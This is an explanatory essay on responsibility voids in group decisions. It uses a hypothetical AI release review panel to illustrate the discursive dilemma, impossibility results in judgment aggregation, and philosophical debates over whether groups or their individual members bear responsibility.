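# Responsibility voids in decisions made jointly by AI models and people

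## How a panel can reach a decision that none of its members supports

A responsibility void is a group decision or outcome for which no individual member can rightly be held responsible. Philosophers and social choice theorists (who study mathematically how groups turn their members' views into decisions) have argued since the 2000s about whether such voids exist. Most of the argument concerns courts and committees that vote on several linked questions. The same issue now arises in AI, where developers combine several models' judgments of one case, review committees decide on releases, and companies divide the building and running of a system among many people.

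The debate starts from the fact that sensible people can follow a sensible voting procedure and reach a decision they all think is wrong. Judgment aggregation, the theory of combining individual judgments on logically linked questions into one set of group judgments, explains how this can happen.

### The release panel

In a hypothetical case, three reviewers at a company decide whether to release a new AI model. Company policy allows release only if the model's dangerous capabilities are low, its safeguards work, and the company monitors its use adequately. All three reviewers have read the same file. Reviewer A thinks the capabilities are too dangerous, B thinks the safeguards fail, and C thinks the monitoring is poor. Each is satisfied on the other two points.

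| | Dangerous capabilities low? | Safeguards work? | Monitoring adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the reviewers has reasoned badly. One failed criterion is enough to refuse release, so each of them would refuse. The panel's decision depends on what it votes on. Under a criteria-based procedure (also called premise-based), the members vote on each criterion, and a fixed rule, the decision function, derives the decision from the results. Every criterion passes by two votes to one, so the panel releases the model even though all three reviewers would refuse. Under a verdict-based procedure (also called conclusion-based), the members vote only on the release itself and reject it unanimously.

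Blocking the model, which looks like the obvious decision, would leave the panel with no reason of its own for its verdict. If the team that built the model asked which requirement it failed, A, B and C would each give a different answer. The panel as a whole would have none, because on every criterion two of the three reviewers think the model passed. Friends choosing a restaurant could accept that, but it is harder for the bodies that List and Pettit (2002) have in mind in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, such as promotions committees, trusts and public boards, which must decide on stated grounds and answer for the result.

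The release is an unendorsed decision. The term covers a group decision that no member supports, as well as stated reasons for a decision that no member fully accepts. The panel's three findings, taken together, are also unendorsed, because no reviewer believes that the model meets all three criteria.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, credits the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager with identifying this pattern in courts with several judges, where it is called the doctrinal paradox. In one of their cases, a court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. One judge accepts the contract but sees no breach, another sees a breach but no valid contract, and the third accepts both. A majority supports each finding, but only one of the three judges supports liability, because only that judge belongs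 to both majorities. In the release panel, no member belongs to all three majorities, so no member supports the criteria-based result.

The discursive dilemma also arises outside courts. It occurs when majorities on the separate questions imply one verdict while a majority, or everyone, favours the opposite one. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), the philosopher Pettit asked advocates of deliberative democracy whether, after a good debate, the members should vote on the premises or on the conclusion. He later used the example of a university tenure committee to draw conclusions about responsibility from the dilemma. List and Pettit's own example has the same pattern as the release table. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution, and each doubts a different one of the three points in favour of doing so.

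The linked votes can take place months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that resolves in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and then in September has to vote on whether to cut other spending. The earlier votes already commit it to an answer, whatever its members now think. A group can also resolve the inconsistency by keeping its verdict and overturning one of its findings, an option that the legal literature mostly passed over, as Pettit points out. If the release panel stands by its refusal and two of its passes, it must conclude that the model failed the remaining criterion. But the votes in the table are symmetrical, so they give the panel no reason to overturn one finding rather than another.

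### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They take a group of two or more people who judge at least two independent propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its denial. They assume that each member's judgments are complete (of any proposition and its denial, the member accepts at least one), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the judgments already made). They then look for a rule that turns the members' judgments into group judgments with the same three properties, and they put three conditions on the rule:

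- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments that rational members might hold.
- Anonymity: swapping the members around changes nothing, so no person's judgments carry special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.

No rule satisfies all of these conditions. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, and that the same number has the same effect for every proposition. Suppose one of three members accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. The last two therefore accept "not both P and Q". P, Q and "not both P and Q" then have exactly two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the group rejects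 all three, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which the group has also rejected.

Larger groups have the same problem. An odd-sized group can be enlarged by adding pairs of members, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair gives every proposition one more supporter, so propositions that had equal support still do. In an even-sized group, half the members can accept "P and Q" and half can accept its denial. A rule that treats equal support equally must then accept both "P and Q" and its denial, or neither.

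A real group avoids the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions, and the release panel shows what the group loses in each case. A group can give up universal domain if its members' views happen to line up, meaning that the members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, majority voting then reproduces the complete views of the person in the middle, so at least that person supports the outcome. The release panel's members cannot line up this way, because each of the three is the lone dissenter on one criterion and would have to stand at an end of the row, which has only two ends.

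Giving up anonymity means letting one person or a small board settle the group's view. The group can instead give up completeness by requiring very large majorities. With k questions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the members to agree on each answer guarantees consistency. The release panel has four questions, counting the verdict, so it would need more than three quarters of its members to agree, which means all three reviewers. It would then refuse the release and have no finding on any criterion. List and Pettit think that most groups bound by such thresholds would be unable to get anything done.

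The remaining condition is systematicity, which List and Pettit themselves regard as the most open to dispute. A criteria-based procedure drops it by having members vote only on the criteria, which then determine the verdict. This works as long as the members agree on which propositions come first, but List and Pettit warn that people often disagree about that. If the criteria already fix the verdict, it is hard to see why a separate vote on the verdict should count for as much. For the same reason, it may not be very troubling if the criteria produce a verdict that a majority rejects, but it is more troubling if every member rejects it.

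### When the criteria overrule everyone

The economist Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, focuses on that harder case. He asks whether a group that votes on each criterion and derives its decision from the results can be sure of never overruling its members' unanimous view of the decision itself, a guarantee economists call the Pareto principle. He assumes that the group settles each criterion separately, that an extra yes vote never turns a pass into a fail, and that the group follows its members wherever they all agree on a criterion. He also assumes that the decision function is monotonic, meaning that each criterion always counts in the same direction, whatever the results on the other criteria.

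A rule like the release panel's can guarantee that at least one member supports the panel's decision. If all K criteria are necessary, the guarantee holds when a criterion passes only if more than 1 − 1/K of the members accept it. With three criteria and seven reviewers, that means five votes. At most two reviewers then reject each criterion that passes, so if all three pass, at most six reviewers reject any of them, and at least one accepts all three and supports the release. With only three reviewers, the same formula requires unanimity on every criterion, which gives each reviewer a veto.

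The remedy fails once the decision function becomes slightly more complicated. Suppose, in a variant of the constructed case, that the policy allows release when the model has at least two of four safeguards. Each reviewer approves the first safeguard and a different one of the other three, so all three reviewers want to release the model. But only the first safeguard gets a majority, so the panel blocks the model. Letting a single vote pass a safeguard fixes this case but fails in another. If each reviewer approves just one safeguard, each a different one, all three want to block the model, but the panel counts three safeguards and releases it. Nehring's inequalities show why no adjustment to the voting threshold prevents both errors. The share of votes a safeguard needs to pass, averaged across the four safeguards, must be at least one half to rule out unwanted releases and no more than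 one third to rule out unwanted refusals.

His general result covers every decision function in which no single criterion is necessary or sufficient. If such a function depends on five or more criteria, dictatorship, in which one member's view settles every criterion, is the only rule that never overrules a unanimous group. With fewer criteria, majority voting is also safe for a few simple functions, such as "at least two of three" or "a and b, or c and d". Some decision functions combine a necessary or sufficient criterion with a more complex condition on the others. For those, the group can respect unanimity only by giving some member a veto or the final say on at least one criterion. How often real panels overrule themselves in this way is an empirical question.

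A group could also stop settling the criteria separately. Under what Nehring calls a maxmin rule, the group adopts the coherent set of findings and verdict whose least popular element has the most supporters. Such a rule never overrules a unanimous view. But in Nehring's example of seven judges in a negligence case, the court's finding on negligence flips when two judges change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care, even though no judge has changed their mind about negligence. He suspects that such a finding merely rationalises a verdict the court had already reached, which would be a serious flaw in a procedure meant to give reasons.

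### Scores in place of votes

A panel can still reach a decision that none of its members supports when the reviewers give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Nehring considers two partners who can make an investment that pays back tenfold if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9%, too low to invest. Averaging their estimates for each event gives each event a probability of 50% and the investment a 25% chance of success, so the partnership invests against the judgment of both partners. Using the geometric mean instead gives the right answer here, but not in every case. Nehring constructs a decision that depends on six events, where any method that treats the members equally and pools their probabilities for each event separately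 must sometimes overrule a unanimous group.

Estimating quantities raises a related difficulty. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who forecast a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which equals the first two multiplied together.

| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
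|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's productivity and employment figures multiply to that expert's GDP estimate, but the panel's medians do not multiply to its median GDP estimate. Median productivity of 106 thousand euros and median employment of 26 million imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. Averages are inconsistent too, implying 3,090 billion against an average estimate of about 3,016 billion. The panel can restore consistency by using the product of the median productivity and employment figures as its GDP forecast, which is the criteria-based procedure again. The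 result matches Expert 3's forecast exactly, so one member supports it, though the other two think the GDP figure is too low. The example is therefore milder than the release panel. It shows that inconsistency can persist when judgments are numerical, and the investment case shows that a unanimous group can still be overruled.

Dietrich and List generalise the point to any problem with an irreducible link among three or more questions, whether the answers are yes or no, grades or quantities. No rule can accept every combination of consistent estimates, always return consistent ones, treat the members equally and have no built-in preference between two rival sets of estimates, while also meeting two further conditions. The first is that the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and the second is that the group's answer doesn't change when a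 member switches to it. Dropping either of these two conditions, though they seem the natural ones to drop, lets some member, in some situation, pull the group's answer towards their own view by misreporting it.

If members judge independently, and each is more likely than not to avoid overestimating a quantity and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it, the medians of their estimates approach the true values as the panel grows. This helps because the true values are consistent with one another. Dietrich and List call the assumptions behind this result very unrealistic. Their analysis also covers combining the inputs of several AI agents, so replacing the reviewers with models that return scores would not remove the difficulty.

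### Whether overruling everyone is a mistake

Nehring thinks that whether the release is a malfunction depends on whose interests are at stake. If the two partners are investing their own money, a case he calls shared self-interest, he finds it compelling that they should decline, because overriding them both would mean telling each that they ought to believe something else about their own affairs. If the same two people are instead trustees managing a fund for a child, they have no stake of their own. Their preferences then don't count in themselves, and their judgments serve only as information for reaching the best-supported decision. He argues that in such a case of shared responsibility, the group may rightly invest although neither trustee would.

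Nehring argues that if the evidence on each criterion has no bearing on the others, there is no reason why it should matter who holds which doubts. In the release panel, each reviewer doubts a different criterion. If Reviewer A held all three doubts instead, the vote on every criterion would still be two to one, but B and C would favour release.

The reviewers decide on behalf of others, so they share responsibility, and by this argument releasing the model could be the right decision. The argument doesn't fit their situation perfectly, because how well safeguards hold depends partly on how capable the model is, so the evidence on those two criteria overlaps. Nehring thinks his argument still holds with some overlap, but he also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's judgments, and he allows that the pattern of a person's answers may be informative if people are less than fully rational.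 He also notices an awkward consequence of his argument. A sole trustee with either partner's beliefs would act responsibly by declining to invest, while two such trustees together would act responsibly by investing. He takes this to mean that the group is an agent in its own right, and Pettit develops this idea into an argument for holding groups responsible.

### What makes a decision a responsibility void

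Suppose the released model does serious harm. Can any member of the panel be held responsible? In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) ask this kind of question about an academic hiring committee whose votes have the same pattern as the release panel's. They ask whether any member can be held responsible if the committee should never have invited the candidate. If no member can, the case is a responsibility void.

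They distinguish responsibility voids from the better-known problem of many hands, in which someone may be responsible but is hard to identify because so many people contributed. When hundreds of engineers, managers and contractors have shaped a product, an investigator may never establish whose mistake mattered. Better records would help in that case, but not with the release panel, which has three people whose votes are all known. If there is a void there, it remains even when all the facts are known.

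Writers on AI also use the term "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm that no person could foresee or control, and the machine is not a moral agent that can be blamed. Some authors use the same term for a void, which can cause confusion. The gap comes from the nature of the machine, whereas any void on the release panel comes from the way the procedure combines votes, since its three members are competent adults who are suitable targets for blame. If AI models replaced the reviewers, both problems could arise together.

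The release is an unendorsed decision, but that does not show that it is a responsibility void. Whether a decision is unendorsed depends on what the members believe, and people are often responsible for outcomes they never wanted. Each criterion passed by a single vote, so any one of the reviewers could have stopped the release. Reviewer A, for example, could have voted no on the safeguards, but A sincerely believed that they worked and would have had to misreport that belief. According to Duijf and Van De Putte, Pettit holds that nobody on such a committee is responsible, while the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees hold that every member is, provided that the member could reasonably have cast an untruthful vote.

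## The case for holding the group responsible when no member is

Pettit clears every member of the panel but thinks the group itself can be to blame for the harm. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, calls this position collectivism. It holds that a group can bear responsibility in its own right, in extreme cases even when none of its members do. The rival position, individualism, holds that only human beings can be responsible. If a careful review of everyone's conduct finds too little blame to match the harm, individualists accept that there is no more to assign.

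### What it takes to be responsible

Collectivists begin with general conditions for responsibility, which adult humans plainly meet, and then ask what else meets them. Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) sets out three. The agent must face a choice in which something of value is at stake, must be able to judge the merits of the options, and must have enough control to act on that judgment. A choice between two identical boxes of soap powder fails the first condition, someone who had no way of knowing about a danger fails the second, and someone acting under an irresistible compulsion fails the third. People can meet the last two conditions to different degrees, so an excuse can reduce blame without removing it.

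List adapts these into three conditions of his own, which he treats as necessary and jointly sufficient:

- Moral agency: the entity acts on beliefs and goals, can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and can let those judgments guide it.
- Relevant information: it has the information it needs to make those judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- Free choice: it has the freedom and control that the choice requires.

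Many animals pursue goals but cannot judge right from wrong, so they fail the first condition. None of the conditions explicitly requires a body or a brain, and List sees no conceptual reason why organised groups or sophisticated future robots could not meet all three.

### How a group becomes an agent

A group agent is an organised group with beliefs, goals and actions of its own. For List, an agent of any kind must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and act to bring the first into line with the second. Even a thermostat minimally meets this test, and a company that estimates demand, aims at profit and sets its prices accordingly meets it more clearly.

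The philosopher Anthony Quinton objected in 1975 that such talk is only a metaphor. He argued that saying the working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most workers are. List concedes that Quinton may be right about social classes, which are too loosely organised to be agents. But economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents, and some theorists of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if scientists cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, we have good reason to believe that it really is an agent, unless other evidence counts against this. However, economists may find it useful to treat firms as agents without needing to, and List himself calls some of these explanations simplistic.

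Judgment aggregation provides a stronger reply to Quinton, because it shows that the panel's decision can change while every reviewer's view on the release stays the same. If all three reviewers doubted only the safeguards, instead of each doubting a different criterion, they would all still oppose the release. The safeguards criterion would now fail, however, and the panel would block the model instead of releasing it. If a group's beliefs were shorthand for its members' beliefs, the same views on the release would always lead to the same decision.

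List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgment on a question depends on what its members think about the whole set of linked questions, not just that one. The members' votes still settle everything, so the group has no mind independent of its members. But someone who wants to predict the panel's decision, or to argue with it, has to look at the panel's findings, because a poll of the reviewers on the release would be misleading.

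The voting pattern alone does not make the panel an agent, however. A spreadsheet could apply the company's policy to three strangers' answers and likewise produce a decision none of them endorses, without making the strangers a group agent. Pettit also expects a group agent to stand by its judgments and to care when someone points out an inconsistency among them, so that outsiders can deal with it much as they would a person. A company with a board, a safety policy and a way of handling complaints can plausibly do this. A panel that meets once and disbands is a more doubtful case. If any group is responsible for the release, the company is a better candidate than the panel.

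An agent of this kind must still meet the conditions for responsibility. Members can put a moral question on the agenda, and the group can have procedures for answering it and acting on the answer. A company can also learn the likely effects of its actions at least as well as any individual can. Control is harder to establish, because a company acts only through people. Pettit's analogy is water boiling in a closed flask. One molecule cracks the glass, but the heat of the water ensured that some molecule would. Similarly, a company's procedures can ensure that some employee will carry out a release, whoever is on duty. The company is then responsible for ensuring that the release happened and the employee for carrying it out, so blaming both does not count the same act twice.

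In List's version of the control condition, the group must have been able to choose otherwise, as when a board considers a safer course and dismisses it, and the group's own decision must have made the difference to what happened.

List also argues that a group's responsibility need not divide among its members, even though the group can do nothing without them. A person's cerebellum contributes to everything the person does, but the person is the one who acts. He thinks this would hold even if a device that was itself an agent took over the cerebellum's work. He also draws on the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that if a random collection of people is responsible for something, we can infer that each of them is. The same inference fails for an organised group, because it consists of its members plus a method of deciding.

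The comparison with the cerebellum shows that an action can belong to the whole without belonging to the parts, but collectivists need more than this because a reviewer, unlike a cerebellum, can object to an action they are helping to carry out. List accepts that members may be responsible for their own roles in carrying out or authorising the group's decision, or in designing the organisation. He denies only that their shares must add up to the group's responsibility.

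### Why each member may have an excuse

Each reviewer answered honestly, followed the company's procedure and would have refused the release, so it is hard to say what any of them did wrong. Collectivists infer that all three have the same excuse. List makes the argument using a three-judge court with the same pattern of votes. If judges are responsible only for verdicts they supported, none of them is responsible for this one. He admits in a footnote that the case becomes more complicated without that condition. Critics reply that the members could have voted differently.

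Reviewers on larger panels have a second excuse. Suppose nine reviewers use the same procedure, and three of them doubt each criterion. All nine would refuse, but every criterion passes by six votes to three. If one reviewer switched from yes to no, the criterion would still pass five to four, so each can say that their vote made no difference. But as List points out, this excuse would also clear everyone who enthusiastically backed a terrible decision that passed by a wide margin. He suggests asking whether a vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough to produce the result. Each yes vote on the nine-person panel meets that test, because any five of the six were just enough to pass the criterion. Collectivists therefore have a stronger argument if they rely on the reviewers' sincerity rather than the size of the panel.

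Pettit adds more familiar excuses, such as not knowing about a risk or acting under pressure that was hard to resist. With enough partial excuses like these, a group can do serious harm while its members deserve little blame or none. Pettit regards this as a deficit in responsibility. He warns that if only individuals can be responsible, people could deliberately organise themselves so that everyone profits from a harm and everyone has an excuse.

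Holding the group responsible closes the loophole and gives its members a reason to improve their procedures. Pettit would sometimes blame a group that does not yet meet the conditions for responsibility, to push it towards meeting them, much as parents treat children as responsible to help them become so. This is a good reason to have a practice of blaming groups, but it does not show that a particular group deserves the blame. The less a group meets the conditions, the more blaming it resembles an incentive scheme.

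David Copp's *On the Agency of Certain Collective Entities* (2006) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Pettit first argues that some groups are agents and then that they can be responsible. Copp starts from cases in which a group seems to have a duty, or to deserve blame, though no member has a matching duty or deserves matching blame. He calls this normative autonomy. Since only agents can have duties or deserve blame, he infers that the group must be an agent.

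Copp's argument extends the position to cases without a vote. If the only manager who can order a safety check is called away by a family emergency, she may have done nothing wrong, but her company may still have failed in its duty to have the check done. Individualists can reject this reading of the case by saying that whoever should have appointed a deputy was at fault, or that "the company failed in its duty" describes a bad outcome without assigning blame. Copp's argument will therefore persuade mainly those who already share his reading of the cases.

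### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Pettit and List both illustrate the deficit with a shipping disaster. On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on its way to Dover. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the death toll at 193. The inquiry's report had confirmed 188 of those deaths.

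The ship had sailed with its bow doors open, and the sea flooded the car deck. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer did not make sure they were shut, and the captain, who had no indicator light on the bridge, assumed they were. The inquiry, led by the judge Barry Sheen, found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, Townsend Thoresen. Managers had dismissed requests for indicator lights from the company's captains.

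No court convicted anyone. English law at the time could convict a company of manslaughter only through a senior individual who was personally guilty, and the prosecution of the company failed in 1990 because it could not show that any such person existed. List quotes a legal commentator who complained that this requirement kept the court from giving any weight to the organisational failings the inquiry had found. In List's view, the law in effect treated the deaths as if a natural disaster had caused them.

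The case is weaker evidence for responsibility voids than its fame suggests. The inquiry found the captain, the chief officer and the sleeping crewman seriously negligent and suspended the two officers' certificates, so some members were responsible. People were troubled that the blame fell on three members of the crew and seemed too small for the harm, while managers who had ignored warnings escaped punishment. An individualist can say that those managers were also to blame and that a defective legal rule protected them. List gets closer to a void by supposing that no individual did anything wrong, but that contradicts the inquiry's findings. The case still shows that a serious fault can lie in the way people's jobs fit together. The company had no system for telling the captain that the doors were closed, and he treated the absence of bad news as confirmation.

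### Who pays, and whether the group gains rights

When a court fines a company, the cost reaches people who did nothing wrong, including any who protested. Pettit answers by separating two kinds of responsibility. Members who carried out the harmful act are responsible in proportion to the part they played. All members also share equally in the group's own responsibility, because membership gives each of them at least a little influence over what the group does. He exempts people who work for a group but have no say in it, comparing them to hired hands. This answer becomes less convincing as a member's influence shrinks. A junior engineer who could have raised a concern at a meeting had some influence on the company, but it is hard to see why the engineer should bear the same share as a director.

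*Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* argues that if companies really have the autonomy, moral judgment and self-control that Pettit requires of responsible agents, a liberal democracy should give them the vote. List's account of rights offers a way to avoid this conclusion. He argues that groups do not matter in themselves, because they have no conscious experience, and that they can have rights only where this serves beings who do matter in themselves, such as people and perhaps some animals. A company may own property because society works better that way, and it would need a similar justification for any political right.

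That reply creates a problem for collectivists. Some people think that blame makes sense only if its target can feel guilt, or can at least suffer from the punishment. List's three conditions require neither. But if guilt must be felt and responsibility requires the capacity for guilt, then his view that companies feel nothing implies that no company can be responsible. Collectivists therefore need an account of blame that requires its target only to be able to recognise a wrong, answer for it and change course.

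### Why a void does not prove that the group is responsible

List, though a collectivist, says we cannot conclude that groups are responsible just because individualism sometimes leaves responsibility voids and voids are undesirable. There may be too little blame to match some harms, and hoping for a guilty group in every such case may be wishful thinking.

List imagines a freak accident in a town centre, where an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians causes a stampede. People are hurt, although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. Nobody is to blame, and the crowd is too loosely organised to be an agent. List notes that one could even refuse to call this a void, since nobody did wrong and no responsibility is missing. An individualist could then say the same about a ferry disaster in which no individual did wrong.

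Collectivists must therefore also show that the particular group met the conditions for responsibility when it acted. The crowd did not, but a well-organised company might have. To show this, they need evidence about how the group worked. They cannot rely on the sense that blame is missing, because an individualist who sees only an accident will not agree that any is.

List reports Hein Duijf's suggestion that an apparent void may reveal a flaw in the theory of responsibility that produced it. One could then deny that the void exists, change the test for individual responsibility, count groups as responsible agents, or combine these responses. Some moral theories would rule out voids altogether. List cites the idea of a "harmonious" morality, which guarantees that people who all follow it will produce the best result available to them together. If the reviewers could together have avoided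 a bad release, such a theory implies that at least one of them failed to do what it required.

The extra premise is hard to satisfy in the release panel's case without also implicating individuals. The panel had control only if it could notice that it was about to release a model that all its members would refuse, and stop. It could do that if a reviewer was free to ask for a vote on the release itself, but then that reviewer could have prevented the harm too. If the reviewers learned the result too late to object, only the company could have built in a check, and the question becomes whether whoever designed the procedure is responsible. Pettit answers that people who set up or maintain an organisation can also have excuses. They may have inherited its rules, or gone along with them reluctantly because they had no better option.

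## The case that the members remain responsible

Pettit's argument works only if every member of the group has a good excuse, and individualists think many of these excuses are weak. Braham and van Hees (2009) give the most detailed reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. They object that Pettit never says what else the members of his committee could reasonably have done.

### What each reviewer could have done instead

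In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees hold that people are responsible for an outcome if they can plan and tell right from wrong, their conduct helped to cause the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid helping to cause it. Their examples of people who fail these conditions are a sleepwalker who makes a mess, anyone who had nothing to do with President Kennedy's assassination, and a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking their life. The three reviewers on the release panel are competent adults, so the argument is about whether their conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid that.

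Braham and van Hees test for causation with a standard from legal theory called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An action is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome and would not have been enough without it. In their example, three walkers find a jogger lying under a fallen tree trunk. Two people could lift it, but all three do. No single walker was needed, since the other two would have managed. But each walker belongs to a pair that was enough to lift the trunk and would not have been enough without them, so all three count as causes of the rescue.

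List's suggestion about votes that pass by a wide margin applies the same idea. On the nine-person panel, where three reviewers doubted each criterion, the test works for the release as well as for each criterion. If the ballot of one reviewer who doubted the model's capabilities is removed, the other eight still guarantee the release, with exactly five yes votes each on safeguards and monitoring. If a second such ballot is also removed, the remaining seven no longer guarantee it. The second reviewer's ballot was therefore a necessary part of a set sufficient for release, and the same reasoning applies to everyone on the panel.

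A person who helped cause an outcome may still have an excuse, so Braham and van Hees add a measure called avoidance potential. They imagine two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment, each of whom would have fired whatever the other did. Neither could have saved the victim, but both are responsible because each could have avoided being one of the killers. An action's avoidance potential is the number of situations in which taking it would not make the person a cause of the outcome. The count includes only combinations of other people's choices that could occur if everyone acted rationally on their own preferences. Person *i*, who did *s*, is responsible for outcome *X* if *s* was a cause of *X* and some reasonable alternative *s′* had a higher avoidance potential, ρᵢ(*s′*, *X*) > ρᵢ(*s*, *X*).

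On the release panel, Reviewers B and C can each fill in a ballot on the three criteria in eight ways, which makes 64 combinations. If all 64 are possible, Reviewer A's options compare as follows.

| A's votes on capabilities, safeguards and monitoring | Combinations that lead to release | Combinations in which A is a cause of release | Avoidance potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 27 | 27 | 37 |
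| No, yes, yes (A's honest view) | 9 | 8 | 56 |
| No, no, yes | 3 | 2 | 62 |
| No, no, no | 1 | 0 | 64 |

If A votes no on every criterion, the release goes ahead only when B and C both approve all of them, and then A has no part in it. A's honest ballot has a lower avoidance potential than voting no throughout, so A is responsible for the release if A could reasonably have voted that way. The same is true of B and C. Braham and van Hees reach this conclusion about the three employees in Pettit's example, who end up with a pay cut they all oppose.

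Pettit says in the employees' defence that they may have been unable to foresee the procedure's likely effect. That could excuse someone who does not understand the rule. But a reviewer who understands it does not need to know how the others will vote, because a no vote can only make the release less likely.

Pettit has a better answer, which is that the members may bear too little responsibility. Braham and van Hees define when someone bears some responsibility and deliberately leave open how much. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility our theories can assign and the amount we strongly intuit is due. By that definition, a gap could remain even if all three reviewers were slightly to blame, because failing to vote tactically seems a small fault compared with a large harm. Braham and van Hees's reply therefore rules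 out a responsibility void in the strict sense but does not remove Pettit's deficit.

### Whether honest reviewers should have lied

Whether the members are responsible now depends on whether an untruthful vote was a reasonable option. Braham and van Hees call reasonable options eligible and leave the criteria for eligibility to other moral theories. A driver who hands over a car at gunpoint could have refused, but nobody could reasonably demand it, so the driver is not responsible when the thief uses the car to rob a bank. Braham and van Hees agree with Pettit that no member of his committee is responsible if untruthful votes are never eligible, but they hold that every member is responsible if such votes are always eligible.

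They think the answer depends on the committee. Where people disagree about values or interests, tactical voting seems acceptable to them, such as voting for a second-choice candidate with a better chance of winning. They are more reluctant to accept it when the members are experts answering factual questions. In later work, which Duijf and Van De Putte quote, they play down responsibility voids, arguing that much voting is strategic anyway. But the release panel consists of experts answering factual questions, so by their own standard their argument is weakest in cases like this one.

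Expecting reviewers to vote this way is also open to a practical objection. If all three did it, each would vote no on everything, and the panel would block the model as they all wish. But it would also report that the reviewers unanimously found the model had failed on capabilities, safeguards and monitoring, when on each of the three, two reviewers thought it had passed. The team that built the model would then try to fix things that most of the panel believed were fine. The company asked for separate findings to have reasons for its decision, and those reasons would be false. If reviewers who oppose a release ought to vote like this, the company would do better to ask them directly whether to release the model.

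A lie could still be justified in an extreme case. Braham and van Hees let eligibility depend on what other people are doing, so lying may be eligible when it is the only way to prevent a serious wrong. Suppose A knew how B and C had voted and was sure that the model would help someone build a weapon. Few people would condemn A for falsely voting no on the safeguards. But we could blame A for not lying only if we could reasonably have demanded the lie, and Braham and van Hees themselves would not demand a vote that the voter regards as immoral.

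On most panels A could also honestly object by saying that the safeguards work but the company should not release the model. If A stayed silent, we can blame A for the silence without faulting the honest vote. A may owe the people harmed an explanation even if A deserves no blame. *Responsibility Gaps* describes a dispute among philosophers over whether being answerable in this way is a separate kind of responsibility.

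So the individualist reply allows some voids. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, Braham and van Hees distinguish causal, normative and epistemic voids. A causal void cannot arise in a vote like the panel's, because on the NESS test at least one member is always a cause of the result. A normative void arises when the members could have avoided contributing only by doing something we could not reasonably demand of them. The release panel's vote creates a normative void if its members had to vote truthfully and had no other way to object.

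An epistemic void arises when the members have good reason to believe something false, and so have no reason to act differently. All three reviewers might pass a model because a standard test, which nobody had grounds to distrust, missed a dangerous capability. People can also be blamelessly wrong about what others will do. In an example from Braham and van Hees, two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether they mean Grand Central Station or Café Central. They guess differently and miss each other, and neither had a choice that made a meeting more likely.

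Duijf and Van De Putte report that Braham and van Hees consider voids to have little philosophical or institutional importance because the conditions for them are so restrictive. This is doubtful for normative voids, because courts, safety boards and scientific committees expect their members to answer factual questions truthfully, and these are the bodies that most often vote on separate criteria.

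### Reviewers who were wrong about the facts

Hindriks (2009), in *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, offers a reply that does not require anyone to lie. He argues that collectivists pay too little attention to whether the members assessed the relevant reasons badly, and he proposes a method for distributing a company's responsibility among its members. The underlying idea, as Braham and van Hees explain it, is that voting for what is true is always eligible, so we can sometimes expect a person with a false belief to have voted differently, and hold that person to account for the mistake.

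Suppose the release the panel approved did breach company policy, so the model failed at least one criterion. A criterion needs two yes votes to pass, so at least two of the three reviewers must have voted yes on a criterion the model failed. If the safeguards didn't work, A and C were wrong about them and B was right. If the model met the other two criteria, B was right about all three. On this approach, A and C are the ones to question, although all three reviewers opposed the release and could have stopped it.

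If the model instead met all three criteria and did harm anyway, the panel applied the policy correctly, and each reviewer's opposition rested on a mistaken doubt. Any fault then lies in the policy. In both versions, whether the reviewers were right about the model matters more than their unanimous opposition, the feature that makes the case so puzzling.

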